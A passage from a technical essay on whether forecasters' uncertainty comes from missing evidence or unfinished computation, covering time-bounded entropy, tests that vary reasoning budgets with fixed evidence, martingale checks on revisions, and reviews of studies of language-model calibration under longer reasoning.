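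Repeated outcomes don't separate the two sources either. Rereading a bit gives the same answer, but so does rereading the recorded result of a coin flip. A proper repeat would draw a new seed from those that fit the published bits. No efficient program can find one, so the tester would have to solve the same problem as the forecaster.

### Is this doubt logical, or is it randomness?

On one view, the doubt about these bits is logical, like doubt about the digits of pi. The generator's code, the earlier bits and a uniform prior over seeds determine an exact posterior, which is close to 0 or 1 even if nobody can compute it.

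Others define randomness relative to an observer's computing power. Dwork and colleagues describe 0.5 as the best computationally feasible understanding of outcomes like these. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give this view a precise form. For a random string X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to strings within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

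length of P + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The second term, for the chosen program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data remains unpredictable within the time limit. The first term, which they call epiplexity, measures how much structure an observer can extract in that time. For a generator that stretches *k* bits to *n*, they prove that the time-bounded entropy for efficient observers is almost *n*, while the Shannon entropy is only *k*. The epiplexity is close to a small constant, because the best feasible model treats every bit as a coin flip. In the example above, the million bits would have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy.

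The difference between the two entropies helps sort questions that a forecaster answers with 0.5. The figures below are in bits per question. The time limit is long enough to compute the digits of pi.

| Question | Forecaster's log score | Time-bounded entropy | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Is the next pseudorandom bit a 1? | 1 | about 1 | about 0 |
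| Is this digit of pi odd? | 1 | about 0 | 0 |

The forecaster could have removed the doubt about the digits of pi within the time limit, but nobody could have done so for the pseudorandom bits. People on both sides accept these figures and disagree only about whether to group the pseudorandom bits with the coin or with pi. Grouping them with pi has the advantage that the label stays the same when computers get faster. Grouping them with the coin is more informative for someone with a fixed amount of computing power, who mainly needs to know whether using it will change the answer.

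However, time-bounded entropy is no easier to certify than grouping loss, because finding it requires finding the best program that runs within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks, which gives an upper bound. For the table's last row, a network that never learned to compute pi would give a bound of one bit per digit, although the true value is about zero.

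Finzi and colleagues also suggest that smaller differences in computing power matter for machine learning, such as the difference between a fixed number of sequential steps and the larger number that chain of thought allows.

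## What should extra computation do to a forecast when the evidence stays fixed?

Chain of thought lets a tester change how much a forecaster computes without changing its evidence. More computation can determine a remote digit of pi but not the result of a fair coin toss. When the source of the uncertainty is unknown, a tester can therefore keep the evidence fixed, let the forecaster compute for longer, and check whether its forecasts change and improve. This test needs only one outcome per question, so it also works for events that happen once.

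### The protocol

The tester collects a few hundred yes-or-no questions, fixes the evidence the forecaster may use, and asks every question at several computation budgets. For a language model, the budget is usually a limit on the number of tokens it may write before answering. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) uses four levels, of about 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. The tester records every forecast and, once the outcomes are known, calculates a proper score for each level. A model can stop well short of its limit, so the tester should also record how many tokens it wrote.

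Holding the evidence fixed means using the same model and prompt at every computation budget, with no search or new documents. The model can still use a calculator, or a program interpreter that cannot reach outside data, because both add only computation.

The claim has to stay the same too, because a model given more computation may change its answer. The tester should fix a claim in advance, such as "952 − 55 = 897", and ask for its probability at every computation budget.

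Turning on a model's reasoning may also change more than the amount of computation, because the model may have had more training in that mode. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Thinking to Recall*, a study of factual questions. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", either once or repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Neither version had useful content and both ran in reasoning mode, but the model answered better with the longer one, so the difference came from computation alone.

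### Facts the model has stored but cannot reach

Reasoning sometimes brings up a fact stored in a model's weights that an immediate answer would have missed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. They count a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it when given the text that preceded it in the original source. They count it as known only if the model can also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at that club. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but did not know without reasoning.

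With more computation, a model may recall a fact it had not yet used. This recall counts as computation if the tester defines the evidence as everything in the model's weights. If the tester counts only the documents in the prompt, the recalled fact is new evidence, just as a search result would be.

For Scientist AI's Predictor, every fact in the training dataset is part of the evidence, even if the network never stored it, because the exact posterior is defined to condition on the whole dataset. Failing to store a fact and failing to recall it are therefore both approximation errors, though longer reasoning at answer time can directly repair only a failure of recall. With other models, a tester can mostly avoid having to decide whether training facts count as evidence by asking about invented people and places and putting every relevant fact in the prompt.

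### How much the score should improve

Let q₁ be the forecast after the shorter computation and q₂ the forecast after the longer one. Since Y − q₁ = (Y − q₂) + (q₂ − q₁), squaring both sides and averaging over the questions gives

E[(Y − q₁)²] − E[(Y − q₂)²] = E[(q₂ − q₁)²] + 2E[(Y − q₂)(q₂ − q₁)].

The left side is the Brier gain, the amount by which the longer computation lowers the score. Now suppose that q₂ is calibrated given both forecasts, so that among all questions that went from a particular q₁ to a particular q₂, a fraction q₂ come true. Y − q₂ then averages zero within each such group, the last term disappears, and

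Brier gain = E[(q₂ − q₁)²].

The score should therefore improve by the average squared movement of the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster first gives 0.5 to every question, and longer computation then moves half the forecasts to 0.1 and half to 0.9. Every forecast has moved by 0.4, so the predicted gain is 0.4² = 0.16. The score falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Neyman proves the identity as a version of Pythagoras' theorem, in which the outcome, q₂ and q₁ are the corners of a triangle with a right angle at q₂. He also proves a version for other proper scores, which uses a different measure of the distance between forecasts. In the example, the forecaster's base-2 log score falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

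The condition on q₂ is stronger than ordinary calibration. A model could first assign the correct probability, 0 or 1, to every claim, then change every forecast to 0.5 after more computation. If half the claims are true, the later forecasts are calibrated, but each has moved by 0.5 and the model's score has worsened from 0 to 0.25. The later forecasts fail the condition because they lose information the earlier ones contained. This is more likely when the two forecasts come from separate runs than when the longer run continues the shorter one.

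### Why the gain is only a lower bound

The expected Brier score of any forecast is the irreducible loss plus the average squared distance from the exact posterior p*. With the evidence frozen, p* is the same at both budgets, so the irreducible loss cancels and

Brier gain = E[(p* − q₁)²] − E[(p* − q₂)²].

The first term on the right is the loss that finishing the computation would have removed from the original forecasts. If q₁ is calibrated, this is its grouping loss, the logical part of the original doubt. The second term cannot be negative, so the gain cannot exceed the logical part, even if q₂ is miscalibrated. In the example, at least 0.16 of the original 0.25 was logical.

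The remaining loss of 0.09 could be empirical or logical. Suppose again that a digit of pi selects one of two urns, this time with 90% or 10% red balls. Computing the digit moves the forecast for a red ball from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, and further computation cannot improve it. Now suppose the forecast is that a string of 50 bits has odd parity, where each bit is 1 with probability 0.1. The forecast should start at almost exactly 0.5, reach 0.1 or 0.9 after 49 bits, and move to 0 or 1 after the last bit. The two records look the same at both budgets, but the remaining loss is all empirical for the urns and all logical for the string.

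A third, larger budget can raise the lower bound, but no budget gives an upper bound, because the tester never observes how far the last forecast is from p*.

If q₁ is miscalibrated, part of the gain may come from correcting its calibration alone. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to events that happen half the time also gains 0.16 by lowering every forecast to 0.5, without further work on any individual question. To isolate the logical doubt, the tester should first recalibrate q₁ on a separate set of questions.

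### Revisions should not be predictable

If a forecaster says 0.7 and expects that more thought will bring it to 0.8, it should say 0.8 already. Its revision may be large, but it should not know the direction beforehand:

E[q₂ | q₁] = q₁.

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A perfect Bayesian reasoner's probabilities form a martingale as it learns from evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their idealised reasoner's probabilities also have this property in the long run, even though they change through longer thinking as well as new evidence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* states that such reasoners do not expect their future beliefs to be wrong "in any particular direction". A trained network has no such guarantee, so a tester has to check whether its probabilities have this property.

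*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to language models by treating a chain of thought as a series of revisions. It fits a line that predicts the revision q₂ − q₁ from the first forecast q₁. If the martingale condition holds, the slope is zero. If, on average, forecasts of 0.3 fall to 0.2 and forecasts of 0.7 rise to 0.8, the revision goes from −0.1 to +0.1 as q₁ rises by 0.4, so the slope is 0.5.

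He et al. call a positive slope "entrenchment", because the model's reasoning pushes the forecast further in the direction it already leaned. But a positive slope can also come from an underconfident first forecast. If events with a first forecast of 0.7 happen 80% of the time, longer computation that moves the forecast towards 0.8 corrects an error. The slope shows that at least one of the two forecasts fails its calibration condition, but we need the outcomes to tell which.

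Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive another check from the same condition. They measure a forecast's uncertainty as q(1 − q) and show that its expected squared movement must equal its expected drop in uncertainty. In the example both are 0.16. The equality also holds over many steps, so forecasts that start at 0.5 should have a total squared movement of at most 0.25 on average. A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.4 and up to 0.7 has a total of 0.34. This can happen on one question, but an average that high would mean the model's forecasts move more than their drop in uncertainty justifies.

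Neither check needs outcomes, which makes them useful for questions that nobody can resolve yet. Both are blind to the case that matters most here, however. The difference between movement and the drop in uncertainty works out as

(q₂ − q₁)² − [q₁(1 − q₁) − q₂(1 − q₂)] = (2q₁ − 1)(q₁ − q₂),

which is zero whenever q₁ is 0.5, whatever q₂ may be. A forecaster who moves every 0.5 up to 0.75 passes, although anyone could predict the revision. The slope is no help either, because nobody can fit one when every first forecast is the same. For questions that start at 0.5, the tester needs outcomes.

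### Noise in the forecasts

A language model asked the same thing twice often gives two different numbers. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that such noise makes even a perfectly rational forecaster look erratic. If each reading has independent noise with variance σ², the squared movement rises by 2σ² and the slope becomes

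−σ² / (Var(q₁) + σ²).

A forecaster whose real opinion is fixed at 0.3 on half the questions and 0.7 on the rest will still appear to change its mind if each reading has noise of about 0.1. The mean squared change between two readings will be 0.02. Regressing the change on the first reading will give a slope of −0.2, because readings that are high by chance the first time tend to be lower the second time.

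Akke and colleagues correct the slope using an earlier reading whose noise is independent. Here, a second reading at the short budget can serve the same purpose. The average squared difference between two readings at the same budget also estimates 2σ², so the tester can subtract it from the movement. The Brier gain needs no correction if the noise is equally large at both budgets, because the noise then adds σ² to both scores.

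### Reading the results

The table shows four possible results for a forecaster that starts at 0.5 on every question. Half the events occur. "Accuracy" is the share of questions on which the later forecast is on the correct side of 0.5.

| Later forecasts | Accuracy | Squared movement | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 90% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 70% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 50% | 0.16 | −0.16 |
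| 0.5 | – | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the forecasts sharpen and the score improves by the predicted amount. The evidence did not change, so at least that much of the original doubt came from unfinished computation.

In the next two rows the forecasts sharpen just as much, but the score does not improve. The forecaster has become overconfident, because events it calls 90% likely happen only 70% or 50% of the time. With 70% accuracy, the longer computation still found something useful, and replacing 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.3 and 0.7 would raise the gain from zero to 0.04. With 50% accuracy, recalibration cannot produce a gain. A tester who sees sharpening without gain should therefore recalibrate q₂, again on separate questions, before concluding that the computation was worthless.

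The bottom row is the hardest to interpret because the doubt may come from the evidence, as with a coin, or the computation may have been too short. For example, a forecast of the parity of fair bits stays at 0.5 until the forecaster has read the last bit, and forecasts of pseudorandom bits would stay at 0.5 with any feasible amount of computation.

The forecaster may also have used the extra computation badly. Gekhman and colleagues found that filler text improved answers to one set of questions up to about 2,048 tokens, but adding more made them worse. They also found that a model is more likely to answer incorrectly if it "recalls" a false fact while reasoning.

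Control questions make a null result more informative. The tester can include problems that the larger budget should settle, such as long multiplications, along with fair coin flips. If the multiplication forecasts do not change either, the model is probably not using the extra tokens effectively. If the coin forecasts move away from 50%, the model is becoming more confident without reason. Success on the multiplications does not prove that the model could have solved the other questions, which may need a different method or far more steps.

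Smaller changes in the forecasts take more questions to detect. When 0.5 splits into 0.1 and 0.9, the predicted gain is 0.16 per question with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a hundred questions are plenty to distinguish it from zero. If the forecasts move only to 0.45 and 0.55, the predicted gain is 0.0025, and it takes about 1,600 questions for that gain to be two standard errors above zero.

### More evidence with the same computation

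A companion test keeps the computation budget fixed and adds evidence. Economists have long run tests of this kind, since a forecast made closer to the event usually draws on more information. For example, Patton and Timmermann (2012) test in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* whether the average squared error shrinks as the event approaches, as it should for a rational forecaster.

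Adding a document can improve a forecast by saving the forecaster computation. A printed table of the digits of pi contains nothing that the definition of pi does not already imply, yet a forecaster who gave a claim about one digit a probability of 0.5 becomes certain after looking it up. Before treating such a gain as a measure of empirical uncertainty, the tester has to check whether the document changes the exact posterior or only makes it easier to find.

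Reading a long document also takes computation, and may leave the network less of its budget for reasoning. An irrelevant document of the same length is therefore a fair comparison.

Even with those precautions, the separate gains from the two tests may not sum to the gain from doing both. The table gives the best Brier score a forecaster can reach on three questions when it computes a digit of pi, receives extra evidence, or does both.

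| Question | Extra evidence | Neither | Digit computed | Evidence added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ball red, if the digit selects an urn with 20% or 80% red balls? | A look at the ball | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the digit odd? | A table of digits | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is exactly one of these true: the digit is odd, the face-down card is red? | A look at the card | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

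For the ball and the digit, computation and evidence are what Neyman calls substitutes, because having one makes the other less valuable. Computing the digit improves the forecast for the ball by 0.09, but it doesn't help someone who has already seen the ball. In the last question, which is adapted from Neyman's case of two random bits, computation and evidence are complements. Neither the digit nor the card helps alone, but together they determine the answer.

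A tester who ran only the two separate tests on the last question would see no gain from either and might wrongly conclude that nothing could reduce the doubt, a mistake that running all four combinations avoids. While the card is face down, the exact posterior is 0.5, so the doubt is entirely empirical even though the forecaster has not computed the digit. Turning the card face up changes the exact posterior to 0 or 1. The forecaster still answers 0.5, but the doubt is now entirely logical.

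## What have experiments with longer reasoning found?

Researchers have often varied how long a language model reasons, usually to test whether its accuracy or calibration improves rather than to find the source of its uncertainty. Mathematics problems give the clearest results because any uncertainty about a proposed answer comes from unfinished or faulty computation.

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

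Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested four models on five sets of competition problems in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*. The evidence stayed fixed while the amount of reasoning varied. They report accuracy but no proper score. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 55.3% accuracy when a prompt suppressed its reasoning and 80.5% when it reasoned in full. On the hardest set, its accuracy rose from 21.0% to 59.6% as its average output grew from about 2,800 tokens to 16,600.

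Qwen3-8B clearly left much of the computation unfinished when it answered immediately. The accuracy figures do not show how much of its uncertainty this explains, because they do not include the probability it would have given each answer.

The same experiment shows why a tester should count the tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompt meant to suppress reasoning shortened the average output by only about 2%, and accuracy fell from 82.7% to 80.4%. Because the output length hardly changed, the small drop in accuracy doesn't show that Gemini gains little from reasoning.

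Li and colleagues also checked whether high confidence partway through means that the computation is finished. They measured confidence by how concentrated a model's probabilities were on each token of its current answer. When they stopped a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters as soon as confidence was high, it solved 44% of a set of hard problems, compared with 55% when it reasoned to the end. So on at least 11% of the problems, it stopped at a wrong answer when reasoning to the end would have produced the right one. Stopping only once the same answer kept recurring worked better. It used 25–30% fewer tokens than full reasoning and lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

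Comparing the long chains of thought that a model happens to write with the short ones is no substitute for an experiment, because models tend to write more on problems they find hard, and their shorter chains are more often correct. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that much of what confidence-based filters detect is this effect of length.

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) let the model decline to answer when its confidence was below a threshold. They found that a larger reasoning budget produced more correct answers and raised the model's confidence in them. But a proper score also depends on the model's confidence in its wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, for a Brier score of 0.24. If longer reasoning raised every confidence to 0.9 without correcting any answers, the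 model would be more confident in its correct answers, but its score would worsen to 0.33.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

For *CALIBER*, researchers at Cohere trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state a probability of success before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewarded the first number for matching the share of repeated attempts that succeeded, and the second for matching whether the particular answer was correct. The models had no search tools, so the evidence was fixed. In one example, the smaller model gave itself an 80% chance of solving a problem about the spread of flu. It then set up an equation that turned out to have no whole-number solution, and gave its answer, which was wrong, a 30% chance of being correct.

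The table gives average confidence on 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 trivia questions.

| Model and questions | Share correct | Correct answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.785 → 0.835 | 0.626 → 0.545 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.936 → 0.868 | 0.912 → 0.646 |
| 7B, trivia | 63% | 0.641 → 0.813 | 0.514 → 0.540 |
| 30B, trivia | 57% | 0.899 → 0.797 | 0.885 → 0.525 |

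The researchers report Brier scores only for the second confidence, but the averages put a limit on the first. Whatever the individual numbers were, the 30B model's first confidence on mathematics had a Brier score of at least

0.817 × (1 − 0.936)² + 0.183 × 0.912² = 0.156.

The model's second confidence had a Brier score of 0.115, an improvement of at least 0.04. A constant forecast of 82% would have scored 0.150, so most of this gain went beyond correcting general overconfidence. The model's forecasts also moved away from 1 on average, for both correct and wrong answers, so the score improved without the forecasts becoming sharper.

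For the 7B model the same limit is too loose to help, but we can estimate the gain another way. If a forecaster is calibrated and a fraction *f* of the events occur, its resolution equals *f*(1 − *f*) times the difference between its average forecast for events that occur and for those that don't. On mathematics that difference rose from 0.16 to 0.29, which would improve the Brier score by about 0.02. The same calculation gives a final Brier score of 0.122, close to the reported 0.130, so the calibration assumption is roughly right, at least for the second confidence.

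One comparison model is a real example of a calibrated forecaster that has not done the computation. It also had 30 billion parameters, but it stated its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics its calibration error was 0.023, compared with 0.022 for the model that also stated its confidence afterwards. But its confidence did no better than chance at separating problems it went on to solve from those it failed, and its Brier score was 0.143, about what a constant forecast would get. The researchers used these same problems to choose which version of each model to report, which probably makes both calibration errors look slightly better than they are. The two errors were still nearly equal, although one model had far more information about its answers.

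Some of the gain comes from seeing how the attempt turned out, rather than from finishing the mathematics. The first confidence is about whether the attempt will succeed, while the second is about one specific answer, such as 16,796. The researchers sampled answers with some randomness, so a model that solves a certain problem on seven attempts out of ten should report 70% beforehand, however well it can assess its own abilities. Asking about a claim fixed in advance would remove this effect.

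A large improvement in Brier score can also come mostly from better calibration. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the 30B model was right 5% of the time. Its average confidence was 0.88 before reasoning and 0.45 afterwards. By the same calculation as before, its Brier score fell from at least 0.73 to 0.21, although the evidence was fixed. A constant forecast of 5%, which requires no thought about any of the questions, would have scored 0.047. Nearly all of the model's improvement came from being less overconfident.

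### Judging how confident experts are

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) studied a task that calculation cannot settle. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to restore them. They varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens and gave it no search, so the evidence was fixed.

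| Thinking budget | Accuracy on climate statements |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 41.7% |
| Best result, between 64 and 192 tokens | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

A second task was to classify how strong the evidence is that various substances and exposures cause cancer. Accuracy was 66.9% without reasoning and 62.2% with the largest reasoning budget.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration. I think this claims more than the climate figures support. The model was exactly as accurate with the largest budget as with none. With 300 statements, chance alone typically shifts measured accuracy by almost three points, so the early rise of 3.3 points may mean little. The drop at 768 tokens is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the lowest result among the many budgets tested.

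Their measure of overconfidence also differs from the usual one. They scored the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and compared the model's average with the experts'. On the climate statements, the model's excess rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens, so it increasingly overestimated how confident the experts were. The model never stated a probability that its own label was correct, so the results give no proper score and no calibration error in the usual sense.

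Adding search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 45.0% to 88.3%, and that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues suggest that access to information may matter more than depth of reasoning. That is surely right on this task, but possibly because the models could look up the answers. The IPCC prints each label in brackets at the end of the sentence, so a model that found the sentence would also have found its label. The researchers built the dataset from these printed labels, and they do not say that they kept the reports out of the search results.

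It is also unclear what evidence the model had. The researchers acknowledge that the IPCC's findings are probably in the training data. If the model had stored some of the labels, its doubt about them was a failure of recall, which longer reasoning can sometimes fix. Otherwise, longer reasoning could only help it guess better from the wording. The model did not improve with larger budgets, but this is weak evidence about whether it had stored the labels, because the experiment included no questions that it should have been able to resolve with more reasoning.

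### Newer models and population statistics

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, studied a similar question with nine newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models estimated 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and gave a 95% interval for each. Most models answered at low, medium and high effort, without search. The researchers measured how often the intervals contained the true value and scored the answers by negative log-likelihood, which is closely related to the log score.

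Across all the models, neither measure changed reliably with reasoning effort. The 95% intervals contained the truth only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. The only consistent change was that the intervals widened as effort increased, so on average the models became less sharp but no better calibrated.

Some models differed from the average. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% of the true value at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high, and its likelihood also improved. Some other models seemed to do better at low effort, but this was partly because they had answered fewer and easier questions. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions at low effort because it used up its 2,000 tokens first. A comparison of effort levels should therefore include only questions answered at every level, or count a missing answer as a forecast.

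In a small experiment at low effort, Hobor and colleagues gave four of the models web search. The estimates got worse overall. Search improved the answer on only 39.8% of the matched questions, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140%. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, and its improvement was not statistically significant. Extra evidence cannot worsen the expected score of a reasoner that computes exact posteriors from a correct prior, so this suggests that the models used the search results badly.

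This study comes close to testing every combination of computation and evidence. It covers low effort without search, high effort without search, and low effort with search, but not high effort with search. Testing that combination would show whether a model that mishandles search results at low effort can use them when it has longer to think.

### How predictable are the revisions?

These studies all compare forecasts made at different budgets. In the paper that introduced the Martingale Score, He and colleagues instead looked at how beliefs change within a single chain of thought. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on real forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. The models could not search, so the evidence was fixed.

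GPT-4o, rather than the models themselves, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step. The researchers then measured how well the current probability predicted the next change. The slope of this relationship was positive, which they call entrenchment, in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. For forecasting questions, the average slope was 0.037 per step. If that slope applied at each of ten steps to forecasts centred on 0.5, a forecast of 0.70 would drift to about 0.79.

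Such drift sharpens the forecasts but doesn't necessarily improve them. In the forecasting experiments, on questions with known outcomes, setups with slopes near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score for a constant forecast of 0.5, while setups with slopes around 0.04 scored slightly worse. Reasoning tended to move beliefs slightly towards the truth. Asking the models to think critically made almost no difference to the average slope.

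The judging method may have inflated the slopes. The judge received all the steps in one prompt and was told to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones. If later steps influenced its ratings of earlier ones anyway, the slope would be positive even for a perfectly rational reasoner. Suppose a model's real forecast starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest. A judge influenced by the endings might rate the starting points as 0.6 and 0.4. The forecasts would then seem to rise from 0.6 and fall from 0.4, which looks like strong entrenchment. He and colleagues found that the judge agreed fairly well with two human raters, but those raters did the same task, so later steps may have influenced their ratings too.

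Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat movement in a probability as evidence of useful computation. If part of the movement is predictable drift, the average squared movement no longer equals the Brier gain, and we need the outcomes to measure how much the reasoning helped.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasts of elections, sports and appointments usually involve both missing evidence and unfinished reasoning. The three recent studies described here varied reasoning effort or search on such questions, but none varied the two independently.

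In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to models that had no knowledge of that period and had them forecast 330 events. They ran GPT 5.5 at five effort levels. Accuracy generally rose with effort, though the highest level was no better than the one below it. A version of the Brier score showed a similar trend. But the model could search the news, and it made many more tool calls at high effort, so the gain could come from the extra evidence it saw or from thinking longer.

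The researchers also varied the evidence while keeping GPT 5.5 at its highest effort level. Without new articles each day, its accuracy at the end of the simulation was 17.9% instead of 24.8%. In another comparison, the model forecast each event the day before its outcome was known. Its accuracy was 31.2% when it could search freely, and about half that when it received only the results of one search for the question's title.

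*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports Brier scores for GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high effort on 90 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Forecasts made with an ordinary method of thinking and searching were much worse at low effort. A method that broke each question into explicit factors was less sensitive to effort. At medium and high effort, it also produced better forecasts with substantially fewer searches. This suggests that forecast quality depends on how a model organises its reasoning as well as on how much it reads. But the model found different articles under the two methods, so even this comparison doesn't hold the evidence fixed.

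*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of the three studies about evidence, although it did not vary effort. Twelve models forecast 230 Polymarket events at several dates before each event closed. The study's Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771 on average.

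All twelve models did better with research tools. GPT-5.5's score, for example, fell from 0.698 to 0.564 (lower is better). The tools included Python and news search, and models using them worked through many steps instead of answering in a single call, so this result again does not separate the effect of evidence from that of computation. Without tools, four of the models had scored worse than they would have by giving every outcome equal probability, so some of their improvement must have come from better calibration.

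The comparison across dates is easier to interpret. The models used the same tools and started afresh at each date, but more news was available at the later ones. Their average score improved from 0.670 over the earliest third of the dates to 0.606 over the latest third. Without tools it stayed near 0.769, so the questions had not become easier to answer from general knowledge. The forecasts also improved about ten times as much between dates with the most new evidence as between dates with the least. An article published in April usually reports things nobody could have deduced from March's articles, so I would attribute most of this improvement to reduced empirical uncertainty, though the models may also have done somewhat more work when there was more to read.

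### Which results identify the source of the doubt?

A fall in calibration error does not show where a model's doubt comes from. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models further on test questions without showing them the answers, using the agreement among a model's repeated answers as a target for its confidence. On SimpleQA, the calibration error of Qwen3-4B fell from 0.912 to 0.081, while its accuracy rose only from 1.4% to 2.4%. The model had mostly learned to give its answers low confidence. *Don't Think Twice* describes a shift towards overconfidence, which does not identify the source of the doubt either.

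In the mathematics experiments, extra computation removed doubt that the evidence never required. That doubt was already known to be logical, so the results are useful mainly as a check that the test works. For real events, the source of the doubt is in question. The comparison across dates in *Forecast-Dojo* is good evidence that part of the doubt was empirical, but none of the event studies shows how much of the rest a model could have removed by thinking longer about the same articles.

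A small change to *FutureSim* would help measure how much of a model's doubt about real events comes from unfinished computation. In the single-search condition, the query is just the question's title, so the model would receive the same articles at every effort level. Running GPT 5.5 on those articles at all five levels, with Brier scores and recalibrated forecasts, would give a lower bound on that amount.

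## How close do trained networks come to exact posteriors?

Giving a forecaster more time yields only a lower bound on its unfinished computation. But for some problems, the tester can calculate the exact posterior and compare every forecast with it.

The tester chooses a tractable family, a set of problems whose exact posteriors a computer can find, and generates many problems from it. The tester then solves each problem by Bayes' rule and measures how far the forecaster's answer is from the solution. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) calls such a family a "Bayesian wind tunnel".

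A calibration test compares each forecast q with an outcome. A tester who knows the exact posterior p* can instead calculate (p* − q)² for each question, without needing outcomes. For a calibrated forecaster, the average of (p* − q)² is the grouping loss. If this average is small, the forecaster has left little computation unfinished on these problems. Testers could not establish this by having the forecaster reason for longer or by splitting the cases by their features.

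Researchers use several measures of distance. The absolute error is |p* − q|. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p*(y) log₂ [p*(y)/q(y)],

summed over the possible answers y. It equals the average number of bits by which the forecaster's log score falls short of an exact reasoner's. The entropy error compares only how spread out the two sets of probabilities are. It is |H(q) − H(p*)|, where H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). The table compares three forecasts for a claim whose exact posterior is 0.9.

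| Forecast | Absolute error | Entropy error (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.54 |

If the exact posterior is 0.9, a forecast of 0.1 has no entropy error because it is equally confident, but in the opposite outcome. A small entropy error is therefore good evidence that a network is close to the exact posterior only when combined with a second measure.

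### An answer of 1/13

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses a family of functions for which the exact posterior takes a few lines of arithmetic. A hidden function maps each of 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15, to a symbol in the same set. Half the time the function is a rotation, which adds the same number to every symbol and starts again from 0 after 15. Otherwise it is a bijection chosen at random from all the ways of matching the 16 inputs one-to-one with the 16 outputs.

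Suppose a forecaster knows these rules and sees that 2 becomes 7, 11 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 11. All three pairs fit a rotation by 5. What does 9 become?

If the function is a rotation, the first output had a probability of 1/16, and the other two then followed with certainty. If it is an arbitrary bijection, the three outputs had probabilities of 1/16, 1/15 and 1/14. The three outputs are 15 × 14 = 210 times as likely under a rotation. The two kinds of function were equally likely initially, so the exact posterior for a rotation is 210/211, or 0.995.

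A rotation by 5 turns 9 into 14. An arbitrary bijection could turn 9 into any of the 13 unused symbols. The exact probability of 14 is therefore 0.995 plus a thirteenth of the remaining 0.005, or about 0.996, and each of the other 12 symbols gets about 0.0004. The entropy of these probabilities is about 0.056 bits.

A forecaster that can see which symbols are used up but cannot do the addition gives probability 1/13 to each unused symbol. The entropy of this forecast is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits.

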